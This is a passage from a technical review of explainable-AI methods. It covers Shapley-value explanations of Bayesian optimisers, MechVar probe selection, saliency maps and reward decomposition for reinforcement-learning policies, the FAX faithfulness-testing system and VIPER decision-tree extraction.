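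The exact calculation soon becomes impractical as parameters are added, because p parameters form 2ᵖ coalitions. Two parameters form 4, and 25 form more than 33 million. Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleIG*, note that computing the values exactly is typically infeasible even when evaluating each coalition takes little compute. ShapleyBO therefore estimates them from a random sample of orders and conditions. An earlier version of the ShapleyBO paper, *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024), suggests a way to tell whether the sample is large enough. The estimated contributions should add up to the known total, so researchers can enlarge the sample until the discrepancy is smaller than the smallest gap between any two parameters' contributions. This check is sensible, but it can't guarantee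 that the estimates are accurate, because an overestimate for one parameter can cancel an underestimate for another.

### The exosuit study

An explanation of this kind should help people decide when to overrule an optimiser. Rodemann and colleagues tested this idea on a soft back exosuit, a garment that helps its wearer lift things. Its two settings control how much it helps with lifting and with lowering, and the best combination varies from person to person. In an earlier experiment, 15 healthy people had lifted a 2 kg load with different combinations and said which of two combinations they preferred. Rodemann and colleagues turned each person's preferences into a function that gives the value of any combination, and treated this function as the truth.

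Everything after that was simulation. A second Bayesian optimiser played the part of the user. It began with 90 data points, while the main optimiser had 3. At each step the simulated user could accept the main optimiser's proposal or replace it with one of its own. Five arrangements competed:

- the optimiser alone
- the simulated user alone
- a team in which the user stepped in at every second proposal
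- a team in which the user stepped in when the ratio of the two proposed settings looked wrong
- a team in which the user stepped in when the ratio of their Shapley values looked wrong

The last team's rule used only the contributions to the predicted mean. The user accepted the proposal if the ratio of lifting's contribution to lowering's contribution was within a factor of two of the average ratio in the user's own model. With an average ratio of 3, for example, the user would accept any ratio between 1.5 and 6. The team that looked at the settings applied the same rule to the settings, so comparing the two teams shows what the explanation added.

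Rodemann and colleagues ran 40 simulations of 10 steps for each of the 15 people. On average, the team with Shapley values found better settings than all four competitors for every person, and the advantage was statistically significant for 10 of the 15. The 2024 version describes the benefit as lower regret, meaning the total distance between the settings tried and the best possible ones over all the steps. However, the comparison shows the best value each arrangement had found by each step. This is related to regret but ignores bad trials along the way, which would matter to someone wearing the suit.

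The result depends heavily on how much the simulated user knows. When Rodemann and colleagues drastically cut the user's 90 data points, the optimiser alone beat all three teams, including the one with Shapley values. An explanation can show a user that the optimiser's reasons differ from hers, but this is useful only if she has information the optimiser lacks.

The study tried only one alternative based on the proposal itself, so it doesn't support the 2025 paper's further conclusion that no other measure of agreement could replace Shapley values without a loss of efficiency. No person saw a Shapley value in the study. The simulated user applied a numerical rule without fatigue or misunderstanding, so the study shows that the explanation contains useful information, but not that people can use it. According to CISPA, the German research centre where Rodemann works, studies with people are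 the next step.

### Choosing among candidates, or mapping regions

With ShapleyBO, a user who rejects a proposal has to come up with a better one. Masaki Adachi and colleagues took a different approach in CoExBO (2024), which they applied to lithium-ion battery design. As Rodemann and colleagues describe it, CoExBO first learns the user's preferences and builds them into the search. It then proposes several experiments, explains them with Shapley values and lets the user choose. Recognising the better of two recipes is easier than inventing one, and the user can also compare the reasons for each candidate. But her preferences have already shaped the list. If she has a mistaken hunch about electrolytes, the candidates may reflect it, and she could take them as independent support for it.

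TNTRules, short for "Tune-No-Tune Rules", explains regions of the search space instead of single proposals. Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2024), in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, designed it for engineers who receive an optimiser's recommendation after the run has finished and still have to adjust a machine by hand. The optimiser's experiments are few and concentrated around the best settings, so TNTRules samples new settings evenly and uses the Gaussian process to predict the result and its uncertainty at each one. It groups similar points and splits any group whose predictions vary too much. Each group becomes a rule linking a range for each parameter to a range of plausible results. For the chemist, one rule might be that if the temperature is between 175 and 190 °C and the time is between five and seven hours, then the impurity is between 2% and 9%. TNTRules then ranks the rules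 and keeps those most likely to contain a good result.

An engineer can use such a rule to see how far she can change a setting before the result gets worse, and several rules can point her to alternatives that a single recommendation would leave out. But the rule does not explain why the optimiser proposed six hours rather than five and a half, or why it made an exploratory proposal in a region that the filter discarded. ShapleyBO and CoExBO are better suited to explaining one choice in a running campaign.

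Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) tested TNTRules explanations in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, where 213 people online tried to soft-boil eggs in a virtual cooker with six settings. All of them saw settings that an optimiser recommended, and some also saw an explanation as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. People who saw an explanation were more successful and needed fewer attempts, and the format made no difference. But the explanations also included advice on which settings to adjust and which to leave alone. Some of the improvement probably came from this extra advice, which people could have followed without understanding the optimiser any better.

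### A selection rule that explains itself

All these optimisers look for the best result, but telling rival explanations apart requires a different selection rule. *MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026) proposes one for machine learning experiments, where an improved score often has several possible causes. For instance, a model that uses a network of relationships between items may do better because it exploits the relationships, because it is effectively a larger model, or because it uses the network as a shortcut to identify individual items.

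The rule starts with a list of candidate mechanisms, a probability *p* for each, and each mechanism's prediction *m* for every available experiment, which Guo calls a probe. The score of a probe is the variance of the predictions, weighted by the probabilities:

score = Σ pₕ(mₕ − μ)²

where μ is the weighted average prediction. MechVar picks the probe with the highest score, runs it and updates the probabilities. By a standard identity, the same variance is also a sum over pairs of mechanisms, in which each pair *h* and *k* contributes

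pₕpₖ(mₕ − mₖ)²

So a pair contributes a lot to the score if both mechanisms are plausible and their predictions are far apart. For example, if mechanisms A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predict responses of 1.0, 0.0 and 0.9 to some probe, the average prediction is 0.68 and the variance, which is the score, is 0.1996. A and B contribute 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.0² = 0.15, B and C contribute 0.0486, and A and C only 0.001. The optimiser therefore proposed the probe mainly because it separates A from B, which accounts for three quarters of the score, and also because it separates B from C.

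That explanation lets a scientist predict what the experiment will not settle. Suppose the response is 1.0 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.22, the value Guo assumes in one set of tests. The probability of B falls almost to zero. A rises to 73% and C to 27%, which leaves the odds between them almost unchanged. If the scientist had read the split beforehand, she would already know that she needed another experiment to tell A from C.

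Unlike ShapleyBO, MechVar needs no sampling and no average case for comparison, because the pairs are the score written in another way. The score isn't new. If every mechanism's prediction has the same Gaussian noise, the score gives probes the same ranking as a criterion that Box and Hill published in 1967. Guo adds a fast way to calculate the score and the idea of using the pairs to record why the system chose each probe.

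The main alternative to MechVar is expected information gain, which measures how much a probe should reduce uncertainty about which mechanism is right. Guo compared the two on simulated problems with five mechanisms, ten probes and a budget of four. With accurate predictions, both identified the right mechanism every time, but this was an easy test, since random selection did so 96% of the time. When Guo added substantial errors to the predictions, MechVar was right in 94.3% of cases and expected information gain in 94.1%, a difference chance could easily explain. A policy that concentrated on testing the mechanism currently rated most likely against the rest was right in 91.1% of cases, and random selection in 75.3%.

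In another test, models learned to recognise handwritten digits from data in which Guo had planted two shortcuts. The task was to work out how much a model relied on the digits and on each shortcut by flipping, scrambling or removing parts of the input. Guo included a "score-greedy" policy that had the same information but picked the intervention expected to give the highest accuracy.

| Share of mechanisms identified correctly | After 1 probe | After 2 probes | Average over 0 to 4 probes |
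|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 93.3% | 100% | 0.909 |
| MechVar | 88.7% | 100% | 0.898 |
| Random | 82.9% | 94.9% | 0.865 |
| Score-greedy | 62.0% | 90.7% | 0.783 |

(The averages give half weight to the two end points.) The difference between MechVar and expected information gain is again too small to show which is better. But choosing experiments for a high predicted score was worse than choosing at random. This is a warning against reading an optimiser's reasons as scientific ones. "It predicted a good result" may faithfully explain why the optimiser chose an experiment, even if nobody learned from that experiment why the result was good.

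MechVar is also much faster. With 100 mechanisms and 200 probes, it scored all the probes in about 10 microseconds, while expected information gain took 58 milliseconds. That difference is negligible in a laboratory where each experiment takes hours, so the pairwise explanation is the better reason to use MechVar there. However, Guo's experiments measure only how well the rule picks probes, not whether the explanation helps anyone.

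The rule assumes that the predictions are equally noisy. When Guo let the noise vary moderately between mechanisms and probes, MechVar and a version of the Box–Hill criterion that allows for unequal noise picked the same probe as best 81% of the time. With strong variation, they did so only 26% of the time. If the true mechanism is missing from the list, MechVar can't recover it, even though the pairs would still add up perfectly. The robot scientist Adam went wrong in this way over the yeast gene YIL033C.

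### Baselines, linked parameters and wrong surrogates

A Shapley value always compares the proposal with a baseline. In the impurity example, the baseline ("neither") was the average over all the temperatures and times the optimiser could have chosen. The chemist might prefer to use her standard recipe instead. If that recipe already uses the proposed temperature, the temperature's contribution becomes exactly zero instead of −4.1, because the temperature doesn't change. Both figures are correct, but either one explains very little if it is reported without its baseline. Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to explain the settings of learning algorithms in *HyperSHAP*, and they likewise warn that the baseline strongly affects the explanation.

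The runner-up is often the most useful baseline. The contributions then add up to the difference between its score and the winner's, which explains why the optimiser proposed this experiment rather than the runner-up. ShapleyBO's usual comparison with the average can't explain that choice. Temperature may contribute most to the scores of two good candidates, even when time is the reason one scored higher than the other.

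A single number for each parameter also does not show how parameters work together. In the example, temperature alone lowers the score by 3.4 and time alone by 3.0. Together they lower it by 7.8, which is 1.4 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value gives half of this extra effect to each. Wever and colleagues report such interactions separately, so the chemist could see that changing only one of the two settings will lose part of the benefit.

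Correlated parameters cause a different problem. To calculate a coalition's value, ShapleyBO holds some parameters fixed and lets the others vary, which makes sense if an experimenter can set each parameter independently. She can't do this with a mixture, because the fractions of the ingredients must add up to 100%. Fixing one solvent at 60% while another ranges from 0 to 80% therefore produces some recipes that cannot exist. The surrogate still scores these recipes, and ShapleyBO includes their scores in the average.

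Averaging only over possible combinations of parameters avoids scoring impossible experiments, but it can give credit to a parameter that the optimiser ignored. Suppose the score depends only on temperature, and pressure always rises with temperature in a sealed vessel. The proposed temperature lowers the score from 8 to 4. If the calculation lets the two vary separately, temperature gets −4 and pressure gets 0. If it accounts for the link, each gets −2, because knowing the pressure is as good as knowing the temperature. The figures of −4 and 0 better reflect the formula the optimiser used. The equal split shows which readings carry information about the score, but people can easily mistake it for a statement about causes.

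The most serious limit of every method here is that even an exact explanation of the surrogate will be wrong about the experiment if the surrogate is wrong. If the beam was misaligned for two earlier readings, ShapleyBO will correctly report that the optimiser chose a spot for its high predicted value, even though the prediction is worthless. TNTRules has the same weakness. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the Gaussian process fits well enough, and their "correctness" score measures agreement with the model, so a list of rules could get top marks and still send an engineer to the wrong settings.

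The uncertainty can also be wrong, and this is harder to spot. With a correlation of 0.8 between an old reading and a new candidate, the uncertainty fell to 0.6 of its original value. If the true correlation is only 0.2, it should have fallen only to 0.98. An optimiser with the wrong kernel would therefore treat a nearly unexplored region as fairly well known, and an explanation of its choices would show little reason to explore there. Rodemann and colleagues leave open how stable their contributions are when the kernel, the noise or the random seed changes. Researchers who rely on such an explanation can refit the surrogate with another reasonable kernel and check whether the same parameters still matter. They can also remove each past result in turn, predict it from the others and count how often it falls within two standard errors of the prediction, which should be about 95% of the time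 for a good surrogate.

The proposed experiment also tests the surrogate. In the example, the optimiser predicted an impurity of 5% with an uncertainty of 2.4. If the laboratory runs the recipe and measures 15%, the result is more than four standard errors from the prediction. Temperature's contribution of −3.5 to the predicted mean would still be a faithful account of why the optimiser chose the recipe, but the chemist should no longer use it as a guide to the reaction.

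## Why did the trained policy take this action?

A trained policy is harder to explain than a Bayesian optimiser because most of the reasons for its actions are not in the calculation that produces them. Those reasons may be consequences that arrive many steps later, or training episodes that ended months ago. An image classifier has no delayed consequences to explain, because each label is right or wrong on its own.

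Take an agent that builds molecules one edit at a time. It may attach a bromine atom that makes the molecule worse, because a later edit can swap the bromine for something useful. Reinforcement learning handles such delays by adding up all future rewards and shrinking each one by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an edit that gives a reward of −0.2 now and 1 three steps later is worth −0.2 + 0.9³ ≈ 0.53. An edit that gives 0.3 now and nothing afterwards is worth only 0.3. A chemist who looked only at the next molecule would think the agent had made a mistake by choosing the first edit.

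However, the network usually doesn't plan those later steps before it acts. It may add bromine because doing so led to high rewards in earlier episodes, even to a molecule where the swap is impossible. In that case, we would explain the edit by the network's training rather than by the edit's future consequences.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between explaining the agent's behaviour (it added bromine), the outcome (the final molecule was potent) and the prediction (its value estimate was 0.53). An explanation of one can mislead people about the others. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way to classify explanation methods, so it helps to ask which question each method answers.

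### Saliency maps

Perturbation saliency shows which parts of an image affected an action. It blurs a small patch of the image, feeds the result to the policy and measures how much the output changes. It repeats this across the image and colours each patch by the size of the change to produce a heat map. Other versions calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or mask whole objects instead of patches.

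The saliency map accurately records how the network responded to blurring, but it can mislead people who treat it as the agent's reason for acting. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver in a video game and mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

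Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations in versions of two Atari games whose internal state they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. People had often said that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball into it, and the saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. If the agent aims at tunnels, the highlighting should move with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the bricks shifted left and strengthened when they shifted right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent had probably not learned a general rule about tunnels.

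In the other game, Amidar, the player walks through passages and avoids enemies. The maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen, so Atrey and colleagues froze it, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero from time to time, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, often because it died early. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but the highlighting on the score looked similar whether a change did little harm or a lot.

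Atrey and colleagues also thought, from watching the maps, that enemies lit up more when they came close. In 1,000 recorded frames, they found almost no such pattern. One of the five enemies lit up slightly more at short range (the correlation between distance and saliency was −0.28), but this link almost vanished (−0.03) when the researchers moved the enemies.

Atrey and colleagues studied only two games and one type of agent, but one of their objections to saliency maps applies widely. Blurring a patch creates an image unlike any the policy met in training, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how it responds to real images. Suppose an agent that steers an electron microscope zooms in on a spot, and the saliency map highlights a boundary between two crystal grains. A better test than blurring is to give the policy an image with the boundary somewhere else and see whether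 it zooms in there. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses like this one, then testing them. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) also conclude, in their survey of explainable reinforcement learning, that saliency is not enough to explain an agent.

### Shapley values for policies

Many scientific agents act on lists of readings instead of images. Shapley values measure how much each reading contributed, using the same average over orderings that ShapleyBO uses for an acquisition score. But researchers first have to decide what quantity to divide among the readings. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) found that earlier work had often skipped this step. Researchers studying traffic signals, drones and robots had simply applied standard Shapley software to a policy or a value function.

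One option is to divide the probability of the action among the features the agent observes. For example, an agent at a junction might turn left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, even though both routes are equally short. This method correctly gives the sign a large share of the probability of turning left. But the agent doesn't need the sign to do well, because either route would serve it equally well.

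Another option is to divide the predicted value among the state's features, but this can mislead even more. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent on a small grid whose best move is north from every square. The predicted return for going north is 8 from either square in the bottom row and 9 from either square in the row above. If the agent's position is unknown, the predicted return is 8.5 on average. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a contribution of −0.5. Yet the agent would go north and collect the same reward without knowing this coordinate.

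Their own method divides performance:

1. Hide some of the readings from the agent in the state of interest.
2. Let it choose as it typically does in states that match the readings it can still see.
3. Let it continue with its normal policy, and measure the average return.
4. Repeat this for every group of readings, and use the Shapley formula to divide the change in return among them.

In the road-sign example, the sign's contribution is now zero. When a simulated taxi had not yet picked up its passenger, the destination's contribution was negative, which surprised Beechey and colleagues. An agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination too early.

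An engineer working on a plasma controller could use both kinds of explanation. A sensor that strongly affects the coil voltages but contributes nothing to performance is a possible weakness, because a fault in it could disturb the plasma. A sensor that contributes a lot to performance may need a backup.

However, the calculation takes a lot of computing power. The 2022 tokamak controller took in 92 measurements, which form about 5 × 10²⁷ groups. Beechey and colleagues suggest treating related readings as one, which also makes the answer easier to read. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another solution, which is to train a model to estimate the contributions instead of starting again for each new state. Magnetic readings also depend on each other, but standard Shapley software treats them as independent, which causes the same problem as linked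 parameters in an optimiser.

In 2024, a team used a reinforcement-learning policy to steer the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego away from tearing modes, which are instabilities that break up a plasma's magnetic structure and can end the experiment. Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, applied Shapley values to a network that predicts tearing modes on the same machine. They found that the shapes of the temperature and density profiles in the core mattered most, while the plasma's rotation had a smaller effect. These Shapley values explain a prediction that a controller might use, but not the controller's choice of action. The team also tested the predictor on the tokamak, where it helped to avoid tearing modes. That result supports the predictor, but testing the attribution would require changing one profile while holding the others steady, which is difficult in a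 plasma.

### Splitting the reward

A chemist may care less about which inputs mattered than about which goal favoured an edit. Reward decomposition can answer that question if the designer prepares for it before training. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, write the reward as a sum of parts that mean something to people. The agent then learns a separate action value for each part, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes how a single network can do this with one output per part. For the molecule-building agent, the total might be

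Q(*s*, *a*) = Q(potency) + Q(solubility) + Q(ease of synthesis)

The agent takes the action with the highest total, and the explanation is a comparison of the parts. Suppose it has two possible edits, with these invented values:

| | Potency | Solubility | Ease of synthesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Edit B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A minus B | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |

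The agent picks edit A because A's gain in potency (0.3) outweighs its loss in solubility (0.2). Ease of synthesis contributes twice as much to A's total as solubility does, but it doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for both edits. A chemist who saw only the row for A couldn't tell this.

With fifteen parts instead of three, she would want a shorter answer. Juozapaitis and colleagues propose a minimum sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If edit A were also better by 0.15 on stability and 0.05 on cost, potency alone would still outweigh the loss of 0.2, so the explanation could leave out stability and cost.

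The comparison also shows that edit B would have scored higher if solubility had counted more than 1.5 times as much, because the loss would then have exceeded 0.3. This threshold is only a rough guide, because an agent trained with the new weights would also make different edits later, and each value in the table depends on those edits. The 0.6 for edit A is a forecast of the reward for potency over the rest of the build, not the molecule's potency right after the edit.

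Because each output depends on later edits, it has to predict its own reward under the policy the agent actually follows. If the potency output is trained as if every later edit will be chosen for potency, and the solubility output as if every later edit will be chosen for solubility, their sum is a total reward that no single series of edits can achieve. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a form of Q-learning designed to prevent this.

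The method could help explain decisions in molecular design. In *Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Kearnes and colleagues (2019) trained agents that add atoms and add or remove bonds. They displayed the action values for possible edits to a molecule, so a chemist can see which edits had high values. But each edit has only one value, which doesn't explain why it ranked where it did. In another task, the reward was a weighted sum of a molecule's drug-likeness and its similarity to a starting molecule. This reward is easy to split into its two terms, so a chemist could find out whether the agent chose an edit for drug-likeness or for similarity.

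Some rewards cannot be split exactly into separate action values because they are not sums. The tokamak controller's reward combined its scores for shape, position and current non-linearly, and drug designers often multiply their scores so that a molecule that fails on one property fails overall.

Many modern agents also have two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates its value during training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to these agents, where the split explains the critic's estimates. Those estimates shaped the actor during training, but the actor doesn't use them when it acts, so it can choose an action other than the one with the highest estimate. When an agent simply takes the action with the highest value, the table accurately explains the choice.

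A 2019 user study by Anderson and colleagues found that reward decomposition helped people understand an agent's behaviour. Milani and colleagues point out that it doesn't show people how to fix a problem. If the forecast for solubility is wrong, they need to know which training experience caused the error.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Experimenters often want to compare the agent's action with the one they would have taken themselves. With a simulator, they can return to the state where the agent acted, force a different action, let the policy continue and compare the results. The output might be a pair of success rates, as in Milani and colleagues' example of an agent that reports an 85% chance of success for the action it chose and 38% for the alternative.

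An average like this doesn't show when the benefits arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) instead predicts the outcome at each future step, for the chosen action and for worse ones. For the bromine edit, the forecast would show an immediate loss and a gain three steps later. A chemist who knows that the later swap won't work in her laboratory could then see which part of the forecast to reject.

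Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons along whole paths in *Know your Trajectory*. They recorded an agent's attempts at two simulated tasks, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft, and ranked the attempts by the importance of their decisions. They then picked the top-ranked attempt with the best outcome and, at each step, made the agent take a different action. Every alternative took longer in the arm task and earned less reward in the landing task.

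This is weaker evidence for the agent's choices than it looks, because Clifford F and colleagues had already picked an especially successful attempt. When they used an older ranking method, some alternatives did better than the original path. They count this against the older method, but such cases are useful to a researcher who wants to know whether an agent chose well, because they reveal its mistakes.

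Even a fair comparison shows only that an action was good. The agent may have taken it because of a crude rule that happened to work. The comparison also relies on the simulator, and a laboratory usually can't run a real test instead, because a sample that has been heated can't be returned to its original state to try a lower temperature.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes how a different situation would have changed the policy's action. For example, the molecule-building agent might have chosen edit B if the molecule had one more ring. This explanation covers only the policy's own behaviour, so it doesn't require predicting what happens afterwards. But the altered molecule may be one that could never exist, so the chemist has to check that it makes sense.

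### Tracing an action to past training

When a policy acts strangely in a familiar situation, the cause may be something in its training data. An agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences, as *TREX* (2026) points out, so removing single data points rarely reveals the cause. Researchers therefore work with trajectories, which are whole sequences of states, actions and rewards.

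Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, developed a method for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. It has four main steps:

1. Turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that similar trajectories get similar lists.
2. Group similar trajectories into clusters.
3. Remove one cluster at a time and train a new policy on the rest.
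4. Compare what the new policies do in the state of interest with what the original did.

If the action changes when a cluster is missing, that cluster is a possible cause, and a person can look at the past episodes in it. For the bromine edit, these might be simulated builds in which the swap always succeeded, and a chemist could judge at once whether they resemble her molecule.

People don't seem to be good at guessing why an agent took an action without help. Deshmukh and colleagues asked volunteers which experiences had influenced an agent's decision in a simple grid navigation task. On average, the volunteers attributed the decision to the wrong factors 30% of the time, and they also missed important trajectories. But this compares their guesses with attributions from the paper's own method, so it can't show that those attributions are correct.

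A retrained policy may act differently even if no data are missing, because training a neural network involves chance. Researchers should retrain a few times on the full dataset to see how often this happens. The method can also miss a cause that appears twice. If the agent can learn to add bromine from either of two clusters, removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Clifford F and colleagues add that it can be hard to tell what the trajectories in a cluster have in common.

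Another limit is that the method must retrain the policy for each cluster it removes. This is practical for a small policy trained on recorded data. Retraining a plasma controller that learned from a very long run in a simulator would take far more computation, and each removal would also change what the agent experienced afterwards.

### A language model that tests its own explanation

All these methods leave someone to turn numbers, maps or episodes into an explanation, and Atrey and colleagues showed how badly that can go. A language model can do it quickly and write it up well, which may only make a wrong explanation more convincing. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, designed a system called FAX that has to test its explanation before anyone sees it. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

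FAX chooses explanation tools, runs them and drafts an answer. It then breaks the draft into claims and checks the basis for each one. It tests claims that come only from unreliable tools or from the language model's general knowledge, using up to three tool calls per claim. Suppose the draft states that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the test refutes the claim, and FAX removes or rewrites it. FAX keeps the claims that pass and either drops the inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

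FAX has four tools. One calculates Shapley values, and another picks out important moments from an episode. FAX may use these two for its draft but not for its tests, since their results can be misleading. For the tests it uses the other two, which both run the policy itself. One edits the state, as in the pickaxe example, and the other searches for changes to the state that alter the action.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX in Crafter, a game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three policies with different rewards. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. Two of these policies could take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain the action. They used 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question, such as why the agent made a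 pickaxe instead of a sword.

Kim and colleagues scored each explanation by having the language model behind FAX use it to make five predictions about what the policy would do in edited states. They then ran the policy in those states and took the share of correct predictions as the faithfulness score.

| System | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
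| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no fixed procedure | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the tests | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency was almost perfect for every system with a language model, regardless of how good its explanations were. Asking the model to reflect on its draft made almost no difference. When Kim and colleagues compared versions that started from identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher on average than the reflection version and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The improvement therefore came from running the policy, not from rewriting the text.

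A score of 0.46 still means more than half of the predictions were wrong. The comparison may also favor FAX, because the score depends on how the policy responds to edited states, and FAX uses the same kind of edit to choose which claims to keep. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a version that got the same number of extra runs without aiming them at particular claims. The tests also depend on the explanation, so an explanation that makes simple claims may get easier tests. The same language model wrote and scored the explanations, although a smaller model from the same family also ranked FAX first. No people took part, so nobody knows whether the explanations help a person predict what an agent will do. FAX also uses about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the tests.

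A laboratory could use the same kind of test on a scientific agent if it keeps a copy of the policy and a record of the readings. An engineer who suspects that one faulty magnetic sensor caused a voltage spike can correct that reading in the record and rerun the policy without running the tokamak. If the spike disappears, the reading was part of the cause. She has to choose a corrected value that fits the other 91 measurements, because otherwise she would be testing the policy on a plasma that could not exist.

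## Can an agent's choices be turned into rules, programs or concepts people can read?

Saliency maps, Shapley values and the other methods for trained policies try to explain a policy from outside without changing it. Researchers can instead produce something people can read, by replacing an opaque model with a readable one, having an agent write its answer as a program, or extracting an idea from a network and teaching it to people. A readable replacement explains its own decisions, but people can learn a lot about the subject from a program or a concept without learning why the agent made its choices.

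### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for replacing opaque models with interpretable ones in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so someone who relies on it for a single decision may be relying on one of the errors.

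Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. Many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely one of them is simple. In one of her examples, three short rules about a defendant's age and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use. A readable model may even be more accurate, because people can see its mistakes and correct them.

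Her claim about accuracy is meant for data whose features already mean something, such as age. It is much less convincing for raw images or long sequences. Nobody has a readable model that predicts protein structures as well as AlphaFold, and a biologist who refused to use AlphaFold because it isn't readable would give up many good predictions. But a laboratory doesn't have to settle whether readable models are as accurate in general, because it can usually fit one as well and compare the two models on held-out data.

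### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Saulières counts 54 works in which researchers trained a readable policy from the start, and 34 in which they fitted a readable imitation to an opaque policy. Half of the imitations are decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", where each path through the questions ends in an action.

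Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method for making such trees, called VIPER. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record its action in every state it visits.
2. Train a tree to give the same actions.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in the states that the tree reaches.
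4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new tree and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is needed because a slightly wrong tree soon reaches situations that the network never encountered, which the first set of examples doesn't cover.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. The weight is the gap between the value the network expects in a state and the value of the worst action there:

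weight(*s*) = V(*s*) − minₐ Q(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the ball in a game of Pong is far away, the network predicts a return of 20.0, and the worst action would lower that to 19.9. The state gets a weight of 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst action would lower the predicted return from 20 to 18, the weight is 2, so the training data will include that state 20 times as often as the first.

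On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that matched the network's perfect score of 21. An older method that weights all states equally needed 7,967 nodes. Balancing a pole on a cart took only 3 nodes (one question and two final actions). Bastani and colleagues gave the Pong tree seven meaningful numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, rather than the screen image. Rudin expects readable models to do well on this sort of data.

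VIPER's trees lost more on a harder task, making a simulated two-legged figure run. The tree earned 4,014 points and the network 4,189, a loss of about 4%. That loss might be acceptable for a readable policy, but a tree with 9,757 nodes is hard to read. Some policies also don't fit any reasonable tree well, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the resulting tree then performs poorly. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are also not the smallest possible for a given performance.

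*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a deep decision tree isn't interpretable because a person can't work through it by hand. That is certainly true of the whole policy, but a single decision is easier to follow because it uses only one path through the tree. The Pong trees were at most 16 questions deep, so a patient person could trace any one action from start to finish. It is less clear whether a list of up to 16 thresholds on velocity and acceleration gives a reason for the action.

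### What 95% agreement can miss

Researchers often measure an imitation's faithfulness by the share of states in which it picks the same action as the original. Bastani and colleagues constructed a case that shows this measure can be misleading. In one instance of it, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A door near the left end leads to a reward of 60, and the right end holds a reward of 59.5. The best policy walks left and goes through the door. An imitation that always walks left agrees with the best policy in 19 of its 20 moves, or 95%, but it misses the door and earns nothing. An imitation that always walks right agrees in only 1 of its 20 moves but earns 59.5.

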